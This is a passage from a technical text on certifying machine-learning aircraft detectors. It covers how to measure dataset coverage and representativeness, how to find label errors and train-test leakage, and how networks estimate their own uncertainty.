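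They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, a near-collision within τ minutes is possible only if the altitude difference is at most

h_max = 100 + 3,200τ feet

where 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near-collision. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Of the 76,416 combinations that remained, 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2,001, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The useful result is the list of 74,415 missing combinations, which developers can turn into new simulated encounters.

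Removing combinations carries a risk. Two aircraft that are moving apart stay safe only if the network does not advise one to turn back towards the other, as a faulty network might. A test set should therefore keep some of these encounters. Stefani and colleagues also stress that one data point is enough to cover a combination. Coverage shows that the network was tested on that combination, but not that its advice was right.

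### Complete but unrepresentative, and the reverse

Suppose 80% of flights are over farmland, 10% over water, 5% over snow and 5% over cities, and the dataset has 2,500 images of each. For this parameter the dataset is complete but not representative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the previous section used to compare distributions over weights, can measure the mismatch. If pᵢ is the target share of value i and qᵢ its share in the dataset, then

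D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.68

A perfect match gives a value of 0. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. They chose these limits themselves because EASA has not set any.

A dataset can also be representative without covering every condition of use. A random sample of 10,000 real encounters is representative by construction, but if a dangerous condition occurs once in 20,000 encounters, the chance that the sample contains no example of it is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%.

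In the DLR simulations, the data covered 89.65% of the altitude bins but failed on divergence from the target distribution, which was 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target was a broad bell curve extending 2,800 feet above and below. The team had assumed that curve for the demonstration, so the failure doesn't show that the data differ from real encounters. The same altitude data scored "good" on another measure, Cramér's V. A developer could therefore turn a failure into a pass by choosing the measure after seeing the results. The team requires each parameter to satisfy both measures.

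Statistical tests are an alternative to measures of distance. The chi-squared test compares the observed count Oᵢ in each bin with the expected count npᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

A large total means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But for the same percentage difference, the total grows with the number of samples n. Suppose half of all encounters should be over land, and 50.2% of those in the dataset are. With 10,000 images, χ² is 0.16, far below the rejection limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows it is about 32, and the dataset fails because of a difference of no practical importance. The DLR team had this problem even with a parameter that matched its target closely, and stopped using the test as a criterion.

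Stefani and colleagues advise checking a dataset's proportions before checking its combinations of conditions. The opposite order seems better, because adding images for missing combinations always changes the proportions, while adding images to correct the proportions leaves existing combinations covered.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when several ordinary conditions combine. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car accident in which the camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Counting white trucks and bright skies separately would not have revealed a shortage of images with both.

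The eight parameters in the table have 4⁸ = 65,536 full combinations, and many of them would be nearly impossible to photograph. Combinatorial coverage sets a more modest goal. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 ways to choose two parameters, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, such as snow with low sun. That makes 448 pairs in total. The pairwise coverage of a dataset is

(number of pairs that occur in at least one image) / 448

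Full coverage shows that every two conditions occur together at least once in the data. If the camera flew over snow only at midday, the pair "snow, low sun ahead" would be missing, and developers would know what to collect.

Covering all pairs of parameter values is a weak requirement. Each image contains 28 pairs, and fewer than 30 well-chosen images can cover all 448. The eight parameters also have 56 × 64 = 3,584 triples, and 30 images can contain at most 1,680 of them. So a dataset can include snow with low sun, snow with a head-on aircraft, and low sun with a head-on aircraft, but no image with all three.

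Checking that a dataset covers every pair of conditions is a method from software testing, where there is good evidence for testing only small combinations. In a NASA database system that Rick Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo studied in 2004, 93% of failures depended on no more than two conditions. Conventional code often has a branch for a particular pair of conditions, and one test can reveal a mistake in it. A neural network has no such branch, so one image of snow with low sun will hardly influence training, and one correct answer on such an image is poor evidence about the next. Developers therefore need a minimum number of examples for each pair. If there are no misses, 300 test encounters per pair support a miss rate below 1%. Any two parameters have 16 pairs of values, and each encounter can count towards only one of them, so developers would need at least 4,800 encounters.

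A related measure compares two datasets instead of comparing one with a list of every possible combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines set-difference coverage as the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If a month of flights contains 400 pairs and 20 of them never occur in the training data, the score is 0.05. Here a lower score is better, and pairs that don't occur in the flights don't count against the training data.

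### Comparing the images themselves

Tags cover only the properties somebody chose to record, so two sets of images could match on all eight parameters and still differ in lens sharpness or the colour of the haze. To detect such differences, analysts can compare the images directly with a sample from real flights.

Maximum mean discrepancy is a common way to do this. The analyst chooses a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two images are, often exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The scale σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. Then

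MMD² = (average k within the dataset) + (average k within the flight sample) − 2 × (average k between them)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near 0. If the averages are 0.60, 0.56 and 0.50, the result is 0.16. To see whether chance could explain that, the analyst shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. A significant result means the sets differ, but someone still has to look at the images to find out how.

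Comparing raw pixels works badly for the detector. A distant aircraft may occupy 20 of the 262,144 pixels in a tile, so the background determines nearly all of the similarity. Analysts therefore usually compare features, the lists of numbers that a network computes in its later layers. They can also look for sparse regions in the feature space. One way to measure coverage is to draw the smallest convex shape around all the data points, but this ignores holes inside the shape. Another is to draw a ball around each point and add up the volumes, which can give a coverage above 100% if the balls overlap. Stefani and colleagues report that estimating the density of points works better when there are many dimensions.

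Checking a dataset's coverage with features the detector has learned is circular. If the detector has not learned to distinguish snow from cloud, it will compute similar features for both, and the map of the dataset will have no visible gap where the snow images should be. The same fault could make the detector fail over snow. Using features from a separate network reduces this problem, but that network has its own weaknesses, especially if few of its training photographs showed distant aircraft. Feature maps are therefore better for finding groups of images that the tags missed than for showing that nothing is missing.

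### Rare conditions and conditions nobody listed

Developers have good reason to collect more images of rare conditions than a representative dataset would contain. They then have to correct for the extra images when they calculate the overall error rate. The error rates below are invented.

| Ground | Share of flights | Test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 80% | 2,500 | 1% |
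| Water | 10% | 2,500 | 3% |
| Snow | 5% | 2,500 | 10% |
| City | 5% | 2,500 | 6% |

The plain average over the 10,000 images is 5%. Weighting each error rate by its share of flights gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% + 0.05 × 10% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.9%, which is the rate to expect in service. The extra snow images make the 10% figure much more reliable than it would be in a representative set of the same size, which would have only 500. But the farmland figure, which has the largest weight, is less reliable because it is based on 2,500 images instead of 8,000. The weighted rate also depends on the shares being right.

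Over-sampling in training affects the network's confidence values. Suppose half the training tiles contain an aircraft, but only one tile in 1,000 does in flight. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix. Multiplying by the in-flight odds of 1 to 999 gives about 0.009 to 1, or a 0.9% probability that the tile contains an aircraft. This calculation assumes that the confidence was accurate for the training mix and that only the proportion of tiles with aircraft differs in flight.

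None of this helps with a condition that nobody listed, such as wildfire smoke or an insect on the lens. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a distinction by De Gelder and colleagues between how much of the ODD the recorded data covers and how much of the recorded data the list of categories covers. To estimate the second, developers could draw 1,000 encounters at random from real flights and ask reviewers whether each one fits the list. If all of them do, unlisted conditions make up less than about 0.3% of encounters, at 95% confidence. But reviewers may overlook conditions that are hard to notice, such as a slightly aged lens.

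The Good–Turing estimate approximates the probability that the next observation will involve a combination of listed conditions not yet in the data. It divides the number of combinations observed exactly once by the total number of observations. If 150 combinations occur exactly once in 5,000 randomly chosen encounters, about 3% of future encounters will involve a combination missing from the data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on this idea to estimate how often a system will meet conditions for which it has too little data. In tests with wearable motion sensors, this estimate grew sharply as the definitions of the conditions became more realistic, so a coarse list of conditions can make a dataset look more complete than it is.

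### Synthetic images

A simulator can fill gaps in a dataset with cases that would be slow or dangerous to collect in real flights, such as a drone approaching head-on in low sun. The labels are exact because the software places the aircraft in the scene.

A network trained on simulated images can perform much worse on real images than one trained on real images. In *CyCADA* (2018), Judy Hoffman, Eric Tzeng and colleagues trained a network to classify every pixel of a street scene, and scored it by the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. Trained on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, it scored 21.7 out of 100 on real streets, compared with 67.4 for the same type of network trained on real images. Adapting the game images and the network's features to resemble the real ones, without using labels for the real images, raised the score from 21.7 to 39.5.

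Using more synthetic training images can sometimes compensate for their differences from real ones. *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson et al., 2017) compared car detectors trained on game images with one trained on real images, testing them all on real photographs from a separate dataset. A detector trained on 50,000 game images did better than the one trained on about 3,000 real images, while one trained on 10,000 game images did worse. The real training images came from different cities and cameras than the test images, so the detector trained on them also faced a distribution shift. Rendering has improved since these experiments, and an applicant would need to measure the gap for the simulator and network being used.

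Unrealistic synthetic images are a harder problem in a test set than in a training set. A test on real images will show whether unrealistic training images have harmed the detector, but unrealistic test images make the measured error rate wrong. Developers can check how realistic the test images are by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing the detector's error rates on both. If the detector misses the aircraft in 6% of the real encounters and 2% of the simulated copies, the simulator makes the task too easy. Close agreement is direct evidence only for conditions where developers have real images to compare, and they mostly want synthetic images for conditions where they have none.

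### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which methods an applicant could use in practice. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *EASA AI Days High-Level Conference* (2024) slides, the team found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and chose about 20 for testing. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes the results of applying some of them to aviation data.

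One application finds damage in photographs of aircraft. Its data contained 5,225 images of dents but only 37 of lightning strikes, split into 28 for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing. The team added 20 altered copies of each lightning-strike image and 5 of each dent image. They then plotted the images using principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers. The lightning-strike points filled the plot more evenly than before, which suggested better completeness, but the dent pattern had changed, which suggested worse representativeness. Neuron coverage, which measures how many units a dataset activates, barely differed between the original and enlarged data, and the MLEAP Consortium concluded that the network was not learning from the copies.

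The scatter plot is weak evidence of completeness here, because altered copies of 37 images add no new lightning strikes. The neuron coverage of the original lightning-strike test set is also hard to rely on, because that set had only three images. The team read the coverage as a hint that the data were representative, at least between the three splits.

Another application converts air traffic radio calls to text. Women spoke in 25.3% of the 75,836 recordings but make up only 4.9% of the world's pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians, and the team rated the representation inadequate. The mismatch was mainly among controllers. Women spoke in 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, against a reference of 20%, and in 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to the reference of about 5%. The additional recordings of women probably help accuracy. A search for combinations of characteristics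 with few recordings found a shortage of women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents, which is more useful for a developer to know.

The third dataset consisted of tables for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The tables cover the full range of inputs, so the team expected no gaps. But when it sorted 94.4 million entries into distance bands it had chosen, 94.87% fell into the band labelled "safe" and none into the band from 1,001 to 2,000 feet. The team concluded that the bands were wrong, not the tables. The same mistake would be harder to notice in a dataset whose true coverage nobody knew.

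The MLEAP Consortium caution that these ratings are meant to demonstrate the methods and should not be read as assessments of the datasets. They conclude that the field is immature and that applicants should never rely on a single method. They recommend checking the data against the ODD before training and examining the trained model's behaviour afterwards. They also ask developers to document which methods they chose and why, so that experts can review the reasoning. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give applicants a threshold to meet.

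### What ISO/IEC 5259 measures

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, covering terminology, measures, management requirements and a process for applying them. Part 2 defines the measures, and some of its terms differ from those in aviation. In part 2, completeness mostly concerns missing entries, such as empty fields or images without labels. A dataset of fully tagged images would score well on completeness even if every image came from July.

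Representativeness is closer to the aviation meaning. The MLEAP Consortium used a ratio from a draft of part 2, which divides the number of relevant attributes in the dataset by the number in the target population. A weed-detection dataset contained 4 of the 48 plant families in a survey of spreading weeds in Europe, so it scored 0.08.

The ratio can equal 1 even when a dataset is clearly imbalanced. A collection of French voice recordings included both men and women, so its score for gender was 2/2 = 1, although men made up 72.75% of the samples and 48.3% of the population. The team noticed this only because they also compared the percentages. They also had to use knowledge of the application to set the acceptable limits. An applicant can use the standard to report measurements consistently, but still has to justify why a given score is good enough.

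### Whether coverage predicts failures

Coverage would be stronger evidence if networks reliably failed more often where coverage was low, but research so far gives mixed results. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that earlier work found combinatorial coverage useful for machine learning, but that its usefulness depended heavily on the dataset.

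In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied how evenly the training data covered combinations of feature values. Uneven coverage sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard measures of which features mattered most to the model did not predict when uneven coverage would lower performance. The team used one public dataset and several classical algorithms, so the results may not carry over to deep networks and images. Still, they are evidence against using a coverage score in place of measured performance.

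Two papers from 2026 connect coverage more directly to errors. *Blind-Spot Mass* splits a model's accuracy into a part for conditions with ample data and a part for conditions with little data, which helps developers decide whether to improve the model or collect more data. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* selects driving images for testing by risk, favouring those with pedestrians who appear small, partly hidden or in crowds, and counts how many contain a pedestrian that the detector missed.

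The aircraft detector's developers could also remove every training image that combines snow with low sun, retrain the network several times with different random seeds, and measure how much the error on such images rises. A large rise would justify strict minimum counts for similar pairs of conditions. If the error hardly changed, the network would probably have learned enough from images with only one of the two conditions, and the developers could use their flight hours to fill other gaps.

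## Finding wrong labels, duplicates and leaks in a dataset

Wrong labels and test images that are near-copies of training images can mislead developers even when a dataset covers every listed combination of conditions, and counting conditions does not reveal either problem.

### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Random label errors partly cancel out in training. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of helicopters as drones at random. Nothing in the images separates that 5% from the rest, so the network does best by predicting "helicopter" for every helicopter, with a confidence near 95%. A large network may also memorise some of the wrong labels. Systematic errors do more harm. If annotators overlooked most aircraft smaller than ten pixels, the network will learn to ignore distant aircraft.

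In a test set, both kinds of error make the score wrong. If the test annotators overlooked the same small aircraft, a network loses no points for missing those aircraft too.

Suppose a requirement allows the detector to be wrong on at most 1% of tiles, where a tile either contains an aircraft or doesn't, and that 300 of the 10,000 test labels are wrong. A perfect network would disagree with those 300 labels and have a measured error of 3%. For a true error rate e and a label error rate λ, the measured error m can be anywhere in the range

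|e − λ| ≤ m ≤ e + λ

The lower limit applies when the network and the annotators share as many mistakes as possible, and the upper limit when they share none. With λ at 3%, a measured error of 1% looks like a pass but means the true rate is at least 2%. A network that meets the 1% requirement will have a measured error between 2% and 4%, but a network with a true error rate of 5% could produce any of those results, so no test score can verify the 1% claim until someone corrects the labels.

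Reviewing the tiles where the network and the label disagree is a quick way to start. Suppose 300 of 10,000 tiles are mislabelled, and the network is wrong on 1% of tiles, independently of the annotators' mistakes. It will disagree with about 394 labels, of which 297 are wrong and 97 are correct. The review would miss only about three wrong labels, where the network made the same mistake. But a network trained on labels from the same annotators may share many more of their mistakes, so reviewers should also check a random sample of tiles where the network and the label agree. If they found no mistakes in 3,000 of these tiles, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of shared mistakes among them is below about 0.1%.

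### Confident learning

Developers can also use a network to decide which labels to check first. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that estimates how often annotators confused each pair of classes. For aircraft images labelled fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone, for example, it would estimate how often annotators labelled a drone as a rotorcraft.

They first divide the images into four parts. They train a network on three parts, use it to predict the labels of the fourth, and rotate until every image has an out-of-sample prediction, which is one from a network that did not train on that image. A network that had trained on a mislabeled image might repeat the wrong label.

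Next, they calculate a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability that the network gives to j on the images labelled j:

t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p(j; x), summed over the n_j images x with label j

Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for fixed-wing, 0.7 for rotorcraft and 0.6 for drone. The developers assign each image to the class whose probability reaches its threshold, or to the most probable one if several do. An image labelled "drone" with a probability of 0.75 for rotorcraft counts as a mislabelled rotorcraft. One with a probability of 0.80 for fixed-wing is not assigned to any class, because the network is usually more confident than that about fixed-wing aircraft. Separate thresholds prevent images of other classes from being assigned to a class just because the network is overconfident about it.

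Suppose 800 of 1,000 images labelled "drone" reach a threshold: 720 for drone, 64 for rotorcraft and 16 for fixed-wing. Scaling these counts so that they total 1,000 gives the last row of the count matrix.

| Label given | Images | Estimated fixed-wing | Estimated rotorcraft | Estimated drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing | 5,000 | 4,950 | 25 | 25 |
| Rotorcraft | 2,000 | 50 | 1,900 | 50 |
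| Drone | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 900 |

The off-diagonal entries total 250 suspected errors, or 3.1% of the images. Of these, 80 are rotorcraft labelled as drones, which suggests that the instructions for telling the two apart need improving.

To find individual label errors, developers rank the images by the network's probability for the given label minus its highest probability for any other class, lowest first. In a training set, they can delete the lowest-scoring images or send them to reviewers. In a test set, they should only send them to reviewers, because deleting images whose labels the network disagrees with would also delete many of its real failures.

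The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people mislabel a leopard as a jaguar more often than as a bathtub. The assumption is doubtful for the detector, because annotators will mislabel a head-on aircraft at 4 km far more often than a side-on one at 500 metres. The proof that the method finds every wrong label and nothing else also requires predicted probabilities accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

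The method's most serious weakness is that it misses systematic errors, because a network that has learned the annotators' repeated mistakes will predict the same wrong labels. It can also flag correct labels on unusual images. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged did not match those that people recognised.

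### Errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They showed each example it flagged to five crowd workers, and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged examples. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of quick sketches.

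In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. Experts then examined a sample of the images confident learning had not flagged and judged 16% of them mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20%, so the method had missed more than two-thirds of the errors.

Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 ImageNet models ranked on the whole test set, but it nearly reversed their order on the mislabelled images. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggested that larger networks had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. Part of the reversal may come from how they selected the images, because the predictions of ResNet-50, a network similar to ResNet-18, determined which labels workers reviewed and which corrections they saw.

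Later audits confirm that ImageNet has many errors but disagree about the rate, partly because they define errors differently. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and that 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes.

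Wrong labels are also more common in test sets of difficult cases. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those that relabelling gave a clear verdict on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Developers who build a stress test from every image the aircraft detector fails on should therefore relabel those images first.

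### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

A detector's dataset can also be missing labels. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to mark every visible object in four datasets. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 60% in KITTI, a set of driving images. The KITTI figure overstates the original annotators' mistakes, because it includes objects in regions they had deliberately marked "don't care". When only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a clear class are counted, the missing boxes amount to 7.3% of the original number in COCO and 2.4% in KITTI. This stricter count offers little reassurance about the aircraft detector's data, because a distant aircraft is much smaller than 40 pixels.

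Wrong classes were the rarest type of error in all four datasets, so basic confident learning addresses the smallest part of the problem. Developers can look for missing boxes by checking objects that a detector reports where the dataset has no label. Penquitt and colleagues found that ranking these objects by the detector's confidence worked better than three specialised methods. At its best setting on COCO, this ranking found 51% of the errors, and 38% of its suggestions were correct. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a tool trained on deliberately corrupted labels. It found 459 real errors in the Cityscapes street scenes, but readers cannot tell from that count how many remain.

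Correcting the bounding boxes in COCO lowered one detector's average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms, from 51.7 to 47.8. The ranking of detectors stayed much the same, which is reassuring for a developer choosing between them, but a safety claim depends on the absolute score.

Moving objects and video cause their own systematic errors:

- **Driving.** A laser scanner measures different objects at slightly different times. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that ignoring this had misplaced boxes by up to 2.5 metres, and that the effect on benchmark scores was larger than the usual gain from a new method.
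- **Landmines filmed from drones and ground vehicles.** The audit in *SULAND v2* (2026) found boxes that began late or stayed on screen after the mine had left the picture. The team relabelled the entire dataset.
- **Small drones.** In two videos, the labels were apparently out of step with the frames. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) notes that some poor results came from such label errors and not from the detector.

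### When annotators disagree

If two people label the same images independently, their agreement gives some idea of how reliable the labels are. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common. Suppose two annotators each mark 70 of 1,000 tiles as containing an aircraft, and 40 of those tiles are the same. They agree on the 40 and on 900 empty tiles, or 94% of the total. But if each had picked 70 tiles at random, they would still have agreed on 0.07² + 0.93² = 87%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

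κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because annotators who follow the same bad instruction will make the same mistakes.

Some disagreements come from the instructions. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) replaced the question "Is it a pedestrian?" with simpler ones about whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. In other cases the image itself is ambiguous, which is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and forcing agreement would hide the ambiguity. Developers can keep the votes as a soft label instead. If 7 of 11 annotators see a rotorcraft and 4 see a drone, the label becomes 64% rotorcraft and 36% drone. With only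 11 votes, the 95% interval for the rotorcraft share runs from about 35% to 85%.

For a safety test, better evidence about the object is more useful than more annotator votes. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drone images taken from the air, used flight logs to establish which drone each recording showed. A position report or a later, closer frame can likewise establish that a speck was a light aeroplane. If the requirement covers aircraft at that distance, ignoring the speck should count as a miss by the detector, even if no annotator could have identified it. Removing ambiguous images from the test would make the detector look better than it is.

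AI models can help check labels, but they also make mistakes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed annotators images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their earlier labels. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. Current models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Guo used two AI models to check ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The models found wrong labels on 4% of the images, while a person labelling without seeing the original labels put the figure at 10%.

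Suggested labels can also bias the people who review them. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class raised the share who chose it by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but had no such effect in KITTI. Reviewers of a test set should therefore choose their own label before they see the model's.

### Copies on both sides of the split

If developers split successive video frames at random between training and test sets, a test frame may be almost identical to a training frame, and the network can get it right by memorising the training frame. This leakage makes the test score too high, whereas similar frames within the test set only make the score less precise. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes the risk in VisDrone, a collection of drone video, where a network could score well by memorising backgrounds.

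Software can find near-copies with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of computer hardware, uses codes of 64 bits and groups images that differ from a central image in at most 6. Its leakage rate is

L = (test images with a group member in the training set) / (all test images)

A random split of that dataset would have a leakage rate of 0.75. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) found that a random split of a collection of shop-product photographs left 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set. The network's accuracy was 43.8% on those images and 28.7% on the others.

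Developers need records of where each image came from, because a hash will not reveal that two different-looking images show the same patient. One public set of brain-tumour scans has 3,064 image slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If a random split puts 20% of the slices in the test set, the chance that a test slice's 12 other slices from the same patient are all in the test set too is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images in a dataset that reuses these scans and found that 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

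Leakage can inflate test scores by a large amount. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study by Yağış and colleagues of networks that detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease in brain scans. Splitting the data by slice instead of by patient inflated test accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets.

In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a classifier that distinguished two models of drone by their radio signals scored 0.74 on macro-F1, an average of its performance on each class, under a random split. When the researchers held out whole recordings, it scored 0.46, about what guessing would achieve. With only four recordings of each drone, the size of the drop is uncertain. In *EchoHawk* (2026), which detects drones by sound, stricter grouping of the recordings lowered one model's detection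 rate only from 0.937 to 0.875.

### Splitting by flight, patient or site

Each group of related images should be kept on one side of the split to prevent leaks between training and test data. Splitting video by time is not enough, because frames from the same scene can still end up on both sides. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways of splitting video for a network that separates an object's colour from the lighting. The quality score was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 when the test frames came from later in the same scenes, and 16.16 when they came from new scenes.

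The right way to group data before splitting it depends on what will be new in service. Two flights from one airfield show the same fields and roads, so a detector meant for use anywhere needs a test with new airfields. If the same light aeroplane was the target on every flight, the test needs other targets too. Two common driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, keep each driving sequence on one side of the split, but the same place can appear on both sides. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) points out that this is a problem for networks that draw road maps, because they may be tested on streets that were in the training data. In medicine, splitting by patient keeps one person's scans from appearing in both training and test data, and splitting by hospital also tests whether the network depends on local equipment and practices.

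EASA's guidance asks applicants to set requirements for labelling and to verify the labels. For safety-related uses, it also says that the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this would allow one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, since they are different data points. An applicant should therefore define independence by flight and by site.

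Grouped splits need more varied data. If all the snow images come from one flight, snow can be in the training set or the test set but not both. The radio study had only one recording of background signals, so there was no way to test drone detection without leakage. Before collecting images, developers have to plan to record each important condition on several flights and at several sites.

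## How a network estimates its own uncertainty

Even a detector trained on clean, well-chosen data will make mistakes in flight. These mistakes do less harm if the output shows which bounding boxes are doubtful, because the tracking software can then give those boxes less weight. The confidence value that the detector attaches to each box does not reliably indicate whether the box is correct.

### What the softmax score means

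For each candidate box, the network's last layer computes a raw score vᵢ for every class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Raw scores of 2 for rotorcraft, 1 for fixed-wing and 0 for drone become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Nothing in the formula connects 0.67 to how often the network is right, even though the three numbers look like probabilities. If every raw score doubled, the network would give the same answers and make the same mistakes, but its top score would rise to 0.87. Training pushes the raw scores in that direction because the usual loss is −ln p for the labelled class, and a network that already classifies all its training images correctly can still lower this loss by making the raw scores larger.

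According to Cima and colleagues, the score would be a probability only if a share p of all answers with confidence p were right. Developers can measure this property, called calibration, and partly correct it after training. The scores must also add up to 1 whatever the input, and developers can correct this weakness less easily. The LED classifier had to divide its confidence between four colours even when the input came from a motor. The aircraft detector can assign confidence to a "background" class instead, but it learned that class from the backgrounds in its training images.

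### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Cima and colleagues show a camera image in which a helicopter fills one pixel out of 12 million. More training images would not help a network identify it, because one grey pixel could be almost anything. Uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the input is called aleatoric. A large, sharp image of a helicopter over snow contains all the information needed to identify it, but a network trained without images of snow may be unable to use that information. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and suitable training images would reduce it.

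The distinction matters to engineers because the remedies differ. They can address the one-pixel helicopter with a longer lens or a shorter claimed detection range, and the snow with more winter flights. The distinction also matters for tracking software, because many tracking methods assume that errors in successive images are independent. Cima and colleagues argue that this assumption may hold for isolated glitches, which can vanish when a single pixel changes, but not where training data were scarce.

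A score of 0.5 could have either cause. Several models trained for the same task can help to tell them apart. The measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual answers measures the aleatoric part, because it is high when the image is ambiguous to each model. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures the epistemic part, because it is high when the models disagree.

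| Two models' answers (rotorcraft, drone) | Average | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

For box coordinates, variance replaces entropy. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) tests methods on signals from optical pulse sensors. It uses the average of the models' predicted variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of their predicted values as the epistemic part. Suppose five models put the left edge of a box at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 pixels, each with a predicted variance of 4. The aleatoric part is then 4 and the epistemic part is 2, so the total variance is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.4 pixels.

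### Predicting a variance

To get those predicted variances, developers give the network a second output for each coordinate. It then reports a position μ and a variance σ², and they train both outputs against the labelled position y with the loss

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The training data doesn't need variance labels, because the average loss is lowest when the network reports a variance equal to its average squared error. Suppose that error is 9 for aircraft beyond 4 km, meaning the network is about 3 pixels off. Reporting a variance of 1 gives an average loss of 4.5, reporting 100 gives 2.35, and reporting 9 gives the minimum, 1.60. The same outputs suit other numerical estimates, such as an aircraft's sideways offset from a runway's centreline, the example in Valentin's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022).

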